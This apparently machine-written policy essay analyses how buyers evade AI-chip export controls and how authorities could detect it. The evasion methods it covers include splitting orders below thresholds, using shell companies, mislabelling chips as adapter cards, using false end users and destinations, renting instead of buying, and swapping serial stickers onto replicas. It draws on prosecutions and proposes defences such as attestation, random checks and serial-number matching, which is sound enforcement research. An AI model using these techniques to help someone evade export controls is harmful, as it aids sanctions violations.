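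An authority could look for bunching in chip orders too, since 51 orders of $9.8 million would stand out on a chart of order sizes. A buyer could avoid this by varying the sizes, but if the average order fell to $5 million, the buyer would need 100 orders, and the chance of at least one check would rise to 87%. But the authority cannot tell from bunching which orders are parts of the same purchase, and honest buyers who want to avoid paperwork will also stay just below the threshold.

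India's state-owned Bank of Baroda disclosed in October 2015 that customers of one Delhi branch had sent $546 million abroad in 5,853 payments from 38 accounts, mostly to recipients in Hong Kong. The average payment was about $93,000. Investigators alleged that the customers kept each payment below $100,000 to avoid closer scrutiny, and that many were for imports that never arrived.

Independent examiners who checked 2% of those payments would have looked at about 117 of them, so the chance of missing them all would have been practically zero. But this calculation assumes that the examiners are honest, and investigators arrested two officials from the branch. An authority should therefore choose for itself which purchases to examine instead of leaving the choice to the bank that handles them. Comparing payments with customs records, as described earlier, would also have exposed the missing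 imports, even if nobody had connected the 38 accounts.

Lowering the threshold does not necessarily solve the problem. In 1990 the Philippines lowered the value above which foreign inspectors checked shipments from $5,000 to $500. The change covered imports from only some countries, so Yang's *Can Enforcement Backfire?* could use the others as a comparison. Importers made less use of small shipments but sent more goods through special export zones, where imports were duty-free. The shifted goods amounted to 2.7% of all imports from the affected countries, and Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance had stayed the same. The shift was larger for products with high tariffs and large import volumes, which makes sense if a new route is expensive to set up.

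Something similar may have happened with AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how, as the United States tightened its controls, demand for chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries whose data centres could rent computing power to Chinese companies. This is a lawyers' account without a comparison group, and Southeast Asia would probably have built many data centres anyway. Still, a scheme that lowered the threshold for purchases but not for rentals would encourage buyers to rent instead.

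### The American exception for small purchases

The closest precedent for a threshold on chip purchases was in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with several exceptions. One of them, License Exception Low Processing Performance, let a buyer outside China and other arms-embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

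The law firm Perkins Coie equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. At that rate, the yearly allowance was about 1,700 H100s, worth around $51 million. BIS described such quantities as well below what it takes to train the most advanced models, but 1,700 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 170 days.

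Buyers could have used shell companies to get around the limit, since each new company with its own allowance could receive another 1,700 chips. Ten companies would have been enough for the $500 million purchase. BIS knew of this risk, and cited credible public reports that Chinese firms had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. The rule also capped most countries at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, but counted only licensed chips towards that cap. Thirty companies, each using its full allowance, could therefore have brought more than 790 million TPP into a country without any of it counting towards the cap.

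The rule had several safeguards against this, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces:

- The limit applied to the buyer's purchases from all sellers combined, however many shipments there were.
- The buyer was defined as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a group of subsidiaries shared one allowance.
- The seller had to obtain a signed statement from the buyer before shipping, and send BIS a copy within 30 days of the shipment.
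- The seller had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, which is about 200 H100s.
- The buyer had to tell BIS when it reached the limit.

Sellers also had to export directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, the United States added a code for these shipments to its export filing system, so officials could have searched for them and added them up. But that system covers exports from the United States, and many AI servers go straight from factories in Asia to their buyers.

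These safeguards were written to cover splitting over time, among sellers and among subsidiaries, but they depended heavily on the buyer's own statement. A seller could not see what the buyer had ordered elsewhere. No independent attestor had to check the buyer's ownership, so a shell company with a hidden owner could have signed the form as easily as an honest buyer.

The statement buyers had to sign was also weaker than the introduction to the rule described. According to the introduction, the buyer would certify that the new shipment would not take it over the limit. On the form in the regulation, the buyer certified only that it had not already received 26.9 million TPP. A company that had received 20 million could truthfully sign the form and then receive another 20 million, which would break the rule. The regulation also let an owner based in the United States or one of 18 allied countries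 count chips towards the allowance of a different company that would operate them. This is convenient for leasing, but it could let one owner draw on several allowances.

There is no evidence of how well any of this would have worked, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before compliance was due to begin, that it was abandoning the rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). A year later, GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, even though BIS had told its staff not to enforce it. BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 and removed the exception for small purchases, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

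A draft replacement, which the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026, would have had more than one threshold. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that it offered quick approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are considerably faster than H100s. Operators of larger installations would have had to accept inspections by American officials. An organisation with 200,000 or more chips in one country would probably have needed an agreement between governments. Each threshold would have given buyers another reason to split their purchases, and they could have avoided the per-country limit by building in two countries.

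### Treating a subsidiary as its parent

For Chinese buyers, US rules go further than adding up purchases by companies with the same owner. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply any quantity of advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company itself is in Malaysia or Singapore. A Chinese group therefore cannot avoid the licence requirement by dividing its order among foreign subsidiaries.

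Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement for the most powerful chips into its new worldwide licensing system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement had been suspended too.

BIS replied on 31 May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the license requirement still applied. The agency did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using chips they already had. In June it added, in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), that the guidance also covers servers and other products containing the chips. Otherwise a subsidiary could have tried to avoid the requirement by buying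 chips already installed in a server.

It is unclear how much Chinese subsidiaries bought during the year of confusion. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) repeats a figure in the hundreds of thousands from one source quoted by the South China Morning Post. The figure refers to chips in the headline but to servers in the text, and a server often contains eight chips. The headline also presents the guidance as closing a loophole, while BIS maintains that the requirement had been in force since 2023.

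Ownership rules do not cover every connection between companies. Another Tom's Hardware article, *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report*, describes a New York Times investigation of Sugon, a Chinese company that the United States had barred from buying Nvidia chips. Some of Sugon's former executives formed a new company, Nettrix, which became one of China's largest makers of AI servers within six months. The article does not say that Sugon owned Nettrix. If people were the only link between the two companies, a search for a common parent would have missed it.

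The November 2026 rule goes somewhat further. Holland & Knight reads the rule's instructions on customer checks as covering control as well as ownership, so they could apply to a company that Chinese managers run without owning many shares. BIS also argues that chips are "for" a Chinese company if that company bought them indirectly or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. That would cover some arrangements with no shared ownership, as long as the exporter can find out about them.

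### Counting by site

The November rule's limit of 12 million TPP for Chinese companies applies to the combined total across linked sites, so a provider cannot avoid it by splitting one cluster between two buildings. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) counts sites as linked if they share workloads or copy data between them as a unified whole.

The rule also covers a provider that grows past the threshold later. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must warn recipients that they will need a licence if they start providing more than 12 million TPP to the restricted companies. Providers already above that level when the rule took effect have 90 days to get a licence. A purchase threshold would miss this gradual growth, because no single order needs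 to be large.

A customer could still rent from several unconnected providers. To match the computing power of 10,000 H100s, it would have to rent just under 12 million TPP from each of 14 providers. If it then networked the sites to train one model, they might count as linked, but each provider would see only its own part. In describing the threshold, the law firm Katten refers to computing power for a single restricted company, whereas Holland & Knight refers to companies in the plural. If the limit applies to each company separately, a group of nominally independent customers could each stay below it.

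The site where chips are installed is one of the best ways to connect orders that look unrelated. Fifty-one companies can have different directors and bank accounts, but if their 16,700 chips are to train one model efficiently, most of the chips will probably end up in the same building or in a few closely connected ones. An attestor should therefore record the declared site on every certificate, and the authority should add up chips by site as well as by owner. Buyers can declare false sites, so someone must visit after delivery. The method also becomes less reliable as developers learn to train models across many small sites.

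### Totals, registers and random certificates

India's tax rule adds up a year's payments, but a yearly total works less well for chips, which last several years. Under the Diffusion Rule, a buyer could have received 1,700 H100s in late December and another 1,700 in early January. A rolling 12-month total would prevent that, but a buyer that took its full allowance every year would still have 6,800 chips after four years.

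Counting the total chips a buyer holds would be better. The Diffusion Rule did this for countries, with quotas that limited the total installed since the start of 2025. It removed chips from the count if they were lost, broken, moved or resold. A count for individual buyers should instead transfer resold chips to the new owner's total. Otherwise a developer could sell its chips to a friendly company on paper, keep using them and start its count again from zero.

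Adding up purchases by owner requires reliable ownership information. Many countries keep registers of beneficial owners, but they often record only people who own or control more than 25% of a company, so five partners with 20% each might not appear. The person listed may also be a stand-in for the real owner, and a register that accepts companies' declarations without checking them will include any false ones. American companies do not have to report their owners to FinCEN.

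An attestor can partly compensate for this by asking where the money came from, since 51 new companies with no income must get their $500 million from somewhere. If the loans all come from one lender, the companies may be a single buyer. But the authority should not treat every shared investor as proof, because an investment fund may own several competing AI companies. A buyer should be able to show that it makes its own decisions and uses its own chips.

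Reports from sellers would make the authority less dependent on buyers' statements. If every manufacturer and server company reported all its sales of AI chips, including those below the threshold, the authority could keep a running total for each buyer. Before shipping an order, a seller could then ask the authority whether it fitted within the buyer's allowance, without seeing what the buyer had bought from competitors. The authority would need to deduct each approved order from the allowance immediately, or two sellers could both receive approval for the last 1,000 chips.

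The November 2026 rule is a limited precedent. Katten reports that it lets companies headquartered in the United States receive chips in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, without a licence if they file monthly reports. Monthly reports would be too slow for a running total, because a buyer could place all 51 orders in the same week. Reports from manufacturers also cover only the first sale, so resellers would have to report too. Private owners of old chips would be much harder to include.

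Random certificates can help catch split purchases that the totals miss. The authority could require a full certificate for a random 5% of purchases below the threshold. The $500 million purchase in 51 pieces would then have a 93% chance of needing at least one certificate. If an attestor who examined one piece discovered the rest half the time, the chance of exposing the whole purchase would be about 72%. With six pieces and a $100 million threshold, that chance would be only 14%, so random checks are a poor substitute for a low threshold when the pieces are large. The authority could set a higher rate for larger purchases and require a certificate from any new company that places an order close to the limit.

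If there were 10,000 small purchases a year, checking a random 5% of them would require 500 certificates, or $6 million at $12,000 each. All buyers should share that cost through the common pool, because the full fee would be 12% of a $100,000 order. The authority should choose orders only after the buyers have committed to them, so that a buyer whose order is chosen cannot cancel and reapply through another company.

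## Relabelling a purchase so that the rule does not apply

Relabelling requires a false description, which splitting an order does not, but it works for a purchase of any size. If the paperwork lists 10,000 H100s as ordinary computer parts, or names a customer in a country to which exports need no licence, a clerk who relies on it will let the chips through without asking for a certificate.

Some false descriptions are much easier to expose than others, because lies about the goods, the customer, the payment and the type of deal each conflict with different records.

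### Chips described as something else

The best-established case comes from Operation Gatekeeper, an American investigation into chip smuggling. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. The false descriptions included "adapter modules" and "adapter cards", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

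Much of the $160 million never reached China. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Hao Global paid its supplier $53 million and that prosecutors think about $50 million worth of chips got through. This roughly fits the US attorney's statement that investigators kept about $100 million more from leaving the country.

An attestor would have had good reason to refuse a certificate. Hao Global had been inactive since its founding in 2014 and worked from a vacant office suite with a fake address. It had almost no assets, but received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. Hsu had also acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the United States without a licence, but this signed promise achieved nothing. An attestor who visited the office and checked the bank statements would have learned far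 more. If the law had required a certificate, however, Hsu might have rented a better office and found a more plausible source of money.

The authorities intercepted some of the chips. Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 in Atlanta in February 2025. In May an undercover agent watched workers relabelling chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day.

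The warehouse is part of a related case against two other men, and the claims in that case are allegations. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong of having workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist, while the export papers described generic computer parts. They accuse Benlin Yuan of helping to recruit people to inspect the mislabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, and of agreeing to tell the inspectors not to mention China. If that is true, people working for the smugglers inspected the goods, and a report from them could have satisfied a rule that required only "an inspection report".

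The laboratory test for H200 exports would not catch this relabelling, because an exporter who calls a chip an adapter card has no reason to send it to the laboratory. Customs officers have to open boxes or notice that the price is wrong for the description. If the papers for the 32 chips in Atlanta had called them adapter cards, the buyer would have been paying around $30,000 each. Spotting the mismatch would require both the bank's record of the price and the customs record of the description.

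A buyer can also conceal chips inside a larger order without describing anything falsely. C4ADS, a research group that traces illicit networks through public records, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 for its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). In its fuller report, C4ADS (2026) counts at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions obtained in this period. The chips came through companies without credentials, as part of multimillion-dollar contracts. An attestor who read only a contract's title and total could miss them, so a certificate should cover an itemised list.

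Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers. The sample shows that this route exists but gives almost no indication of how many chips pass through it. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named and considers its total almost certainly too low. Its method would also miss the relabelling in the Texas case, because a search for Nvidia models will not find a chip that the papers call an adapter card.

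### A buyer who is not the real customer

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the servers were described accurately but their end user was misrepresented. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the March 2026 indictment of three men: Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. It alleges that they had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use, that false documents led Supermicro's compliance staff to believe the company was the end user, and that a logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

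According to the indictment, the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth were diverted within a few weeks in April and May 2025. They also allege that massive quantities went to China over the whole period, but they give no total and do not allege that all the servers went there.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers during an on-site check in August 2025. Prosecutors say the team was looking at non-working replicas and that the real servers had already left for China. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto replicas. Sun then allegedly answered the inspector's questions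 while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

Sun pleaded guilty in November 2026 to four counts, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw and Chang did or how many servers reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large. Supermicro is not a defendant and says it was a victim, but Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that the Justice Department is also investigating the company.

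The allegations also expose a weakness in the earlier suggestion that an attestor confirm an order directly with the seller. If some of the seller's employees are part of the scheme, they will confirm the order anyway. The attestor should therefore contact the seller's compliance department instead of its sales staff, and also ask the chip manufacturer.

Smaller cases suggest that an unsuitable buyer is often easy to recognise. In a Florida prosecution, a supposed property company allegedly served as a front for sending 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia (Fortune, 2026). Prosecutors say the company had never completed a property deal (EconoTimes). Its accounts alone should have led an attestor to question why it was buying AI chips.

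A seller's own checks can work too. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* covers a separate indictment over servers supposedly meant for a Thai company. Nvidia told the trade magazine that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from it. If Nvidia's account is accurate, it withheld the chips because the buyer's story was unconvincing.

### A false destination

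In a Los Angeles case, prosecutors describe shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. The papers seemed valid because chips bound for those countries did not need a licence at the time. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, have charged nine people and allege that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips ended up in China.

C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, the price of around nine H100s. The sample is again small and includes only shipments whose records named the chips.

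American law has since made some of these labels less useful. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter export controls under the rule. Smugglers could respond by naming a customer in another country, such as India, which is on one of the routes that C4ADS found but is not among the five.

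Buyers could also use the exemption for American companies to avoid the rule. Hao Global was an American company, and the chips it bought had to stay in the United States. An authority that exempts buyers because of their nationality still needs to know whether they have somewhere to install the chips.

### A payment described as something else

A bank usually learns the purpose of a payment from the customer. In the B.K. Electro Tool Products and Bank of Baroda cases, customers allegedly invented imports to explain why money was leaving India. The supporting papers in the B.K. Electro case included an accountant's certificates.

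Someone hiding a chip purchase would pay for the chips under a different heading. India's current rule gives buyers little reason to do this, because ordinary import payments are already exempt. If India created a special code for AI chips, a buyer could avoid it by choosing the general import code or describing the payment as a fee for software services.

Comparing customs records with payments can expose both kinds of lie. In the Indian cases there was a payment without an import. If a developer paid $300 million for "software services" and received 10,000 H100s, customs would have a record of an import without a matching payment. An accountant who saw only the client's invoice could miss this, which is another reason to confirm each order with the seller.

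Comparing bank and customs records would not expose a buyer who told both the same lie, for example that the chips were office computers worth $300 million. The authority would then need to check the seller's records or have an officer inspect the shipment.

Lying to banks about a business relationship can itself be a serious crime. On 24 November 2026 a jury in Brooklyn convicted the Chinese technology company Huawei of bank fraud and other offences. According to NDTV Profit's *Why Was China's Tech Giant Huawei Convicted Of Fraud And Money Laundering* (2026), Huawei had told banks that Skycom, a company doing business in Iran, was a partner when it was a wholly owned subsidiary. Prosecutors argued that the false description helped Huawei keep its access to dollar payments.

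Huawei's lie resembles what a front company would tell a bank about its parent, although the case was about telecommunications rather than AI chips, and the lie concerned ownership rather than a payment's purpose. The prosecution was very slow as a deterrent. *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (Frank, 2026) notes that it was already attracting international attention in 2018. The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy and obstruction, and the company plans to appeal its convictions.

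### Renting instead of buying

A company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent time on them in another country. The chips stay at the location listed in the export papers, so neither a customs check nor an on-site count reveals a problem.

For years, companies could lawfully rent computing capacity instead of buying chips, without lying. BIS advised in 2009 that its regulations did not cover computing capacity, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes how the Shanghai company INF Tech rented Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, although it could not have imported them into China.

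Renting computing power remotely is now a large part of China's supply. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. A scheme that certified only purchases would therefore miss a large share of that capacity, even if every certificate were accurate.

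The American rule of November 2026 closes part of this gap. Even if INF Tech's 2,300 chips were only as fast as H100s, they would total about 37 million TPP, three times the 12 million limit. A supplier that knew of such an arrangement would therefore now need a licence. Katten explains that the rule also covers a customer that trains or provides models for a restricted company, so using an intermediary does not avoid it. If a data centre refuses to supply information about its customers, the exporter must assume a prohibited use.

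The rule still does not cover rentals below the limit, which allows about 750 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, these chips would need about 386 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That is too slow for most developers, but they could combine the rented chips with others.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products for an online shopper or videos for a social media user. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But some Chinese companies run large recommender systems and also develop general-purpose AI models, and the same chips can do both jobs. The exemption gives such a company a reason to describe training as recommendation work. A contract would not be enough to establish which work was done, so somebody would have to examine what the machines ran.

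An owner can also disguise a sale as a rental. If a customer pays for the full working life of 10,000 chips, controls the building that houses them and decides who may use them, it has most of the benefits of ownership, even if the contract is labelled a rental. A compute rule should therefore set the same threshold for purchases and rentals, and depend on who controls the chips as well as who owns them.

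Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that imported more chips than Nvidia counted at its sites, shows how hard it can be to tell renting from smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get $2 billion* summarises a New York Times investigation into claims that Megaspeed either made its chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Before November 2026, American law generally allowed the renting but not the unlicensed re-export, and the purchase would have been the same in either case. According to C4ADS, Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

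Megaspeed came under suspicion partly because American officials noticed that it had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. The company denies wrongdoing, and no court has found that it diverted chips. The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products* notes that such investigations can end without charges. The United States nevertheless put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist in November 2026, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

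### Relabelling in trade statistics

Economists have measured relabelling by comparing one country's export records with its trading partner's import records. In the best-known study, *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei did this for Hong Kong's exports to China, one product category at a time. Hong Kong charged almost no duty, so exporters there had little reason to lie. Importers in China owed tariffs and value-added tax at rates that varied by product.

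Fisman and Wei called the difference between the two records the evasion gap:

evasion gap = log(exports recorded in Hong Kong) − log(imports recorded in China)

A gap between recorded exports and recorded imports can arise for innocent reasons, such as shipping costs or delays, but these should not vary with the tax rate. Fisman and Wei found that the gap was about 3% larger for each additional percentage point of tax on a product. If one product were taxed 10 points more than another, its recorded imports would therefore be about 26% lower relative to exports.

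They also found signs that importers were moving goods between categories. The gap for a product tended to be smaller if closely related products had higher taxes. Suppose one type of machine part is taxed at 10% and a similar one at 25%. If importers declare some of the 25% parts as 10% parts, China's records will show too few of the 25% parts and too many of the 10% parts. The study is good evidence that people relabel more when the savings are greater and when there is a similar category to move into.

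The 3% figure would not apply to AI chips, where the aim is usually to avoid a ban or a licence requirement rather than a tax. The method also needs an accurate record from one of the two countries. In the Texas case, the false description began with the export papers, so the importing country could have recorded it too, leaving no gap. The discrepancy Epoch AI noticed was in the opposite direction, with China recording more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded as exports to China. That would make sense if the exporters had more reason than the importers to conceal the trade.

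Trade categories are also too broad to distinguish an AI chip from many other computer parts. An importer who called an H100 an adapter card might not need to change the chip's trade category. Finding a particular missing chip requires records of that individual chip.

### Matching records by serial number

An authority could use manufacturers' serial numbers to track chips and servers from the factory to a data centre. Banks do not handle serial numbers, so the payment would have to include the certificate's number, and the certificate would list the chips.

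| Record | Who would supply it | What a mismatch might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers sold to each buyer | Chip and server makers, resellers | A sale without a certificate |
| Payer, amount and certificate number | Banks | Money from an undeclared party, or the wrong price |
| Serial numbers crossing each border | Exporters and importers, through customs | Chips that left under another name or never arrived |
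| Serial numbers installed at each site | Data centres | Chips that disappeared after delivery |

Suppose the manufacturer reports 10,000 H100s sold, customs records 10,000 arriving, and the data centre registers only 9,000 within 60 days. The authority knows exactly which 1,000 are missing and can block the buyer's next order until the buyer explains. If one of those chips later appears at another site or a repair centre, its serial number will connect it to the original purchase.

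A 60-day deadline for registering chips might have limited the damage in the Texas case. Hsu's first shipment left for Singapore on 25 November 2024. By late January the authority would have noticed that no data centre had registered those chips, a month before agents stopped the 32 chips in Atlanta. The chips already abroad would have been hard to recover, but the authority might have blocked further purchases, which Hao Global kept attempting until May. Matching purchases to registrations would help less against a front company that placed one large order and disappeared.

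The Supermicro allegations show why the serial numbers must come from the chips themselves. If a data centre copied them from stickers on replicas, its list would still match the manufacturer's.

Honest mistakes would create work too. If the manufacturer's, customs' and data centre's lists each had errors in 0.1% of entries, a million chips would produce about 3,000 false mismatches. Most would be spread across different buyers, so software could look first for clusters, such as 1,000 chips missing from one order. The system would also need to record repairs, since a manufacturer may replace a faulty chip with one with a different number.

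Getting people to share the records would probably be harder than comparing them. Manufacturers want to keep their customer lists from competitors, data centres may want to conceal where their machines are, and banks owe their customers confidentiality. The law could limit what each party discloses, so that a bank would need to send only the certificate number, payer, amount and seller. Companies could send serial numbers in a coded form that still lets the authority find matches, and the authority would ask for the details only when something is missing.

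Voluntary cooperation may not be enough. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained of limited cooperation from Supermicro in an investigation of possible false declarations about server purchases. The company says it has been responsive. A legal duty to report would leave less room for dispute over whether a company had cooperated.

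Some governments are beginning to collect relevant data. Malaysia's trade minister has said that the country's data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The United States could ask for similar information when it licenses exports to the five countries it has singled out. China is unlikely to help enforce American export controls, so chips that reached it would usually show up only as gaps in the data. A treaty that included China could require both sides to open their records.

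Serial numbers cannot show who is renting a chip, so the authority could compare a provider's billing records with its electricity use. Running 10,000 H100s at full power for 30 days would provide 7.2 million chip-hours and use about 5,000 megawatt-hours, excluding cooling. If the provider reported selling only 3 million chip-hours, the chips should have used about 2,100 megawatt-hours, plus a small amount while idle. A meter reading near 5,000 would suggest that somebody had used roughly 4 million more chip-hours. That might have been the provider itself, so the authority would still need to examine the provider's accounts and the records of what its machines had run.
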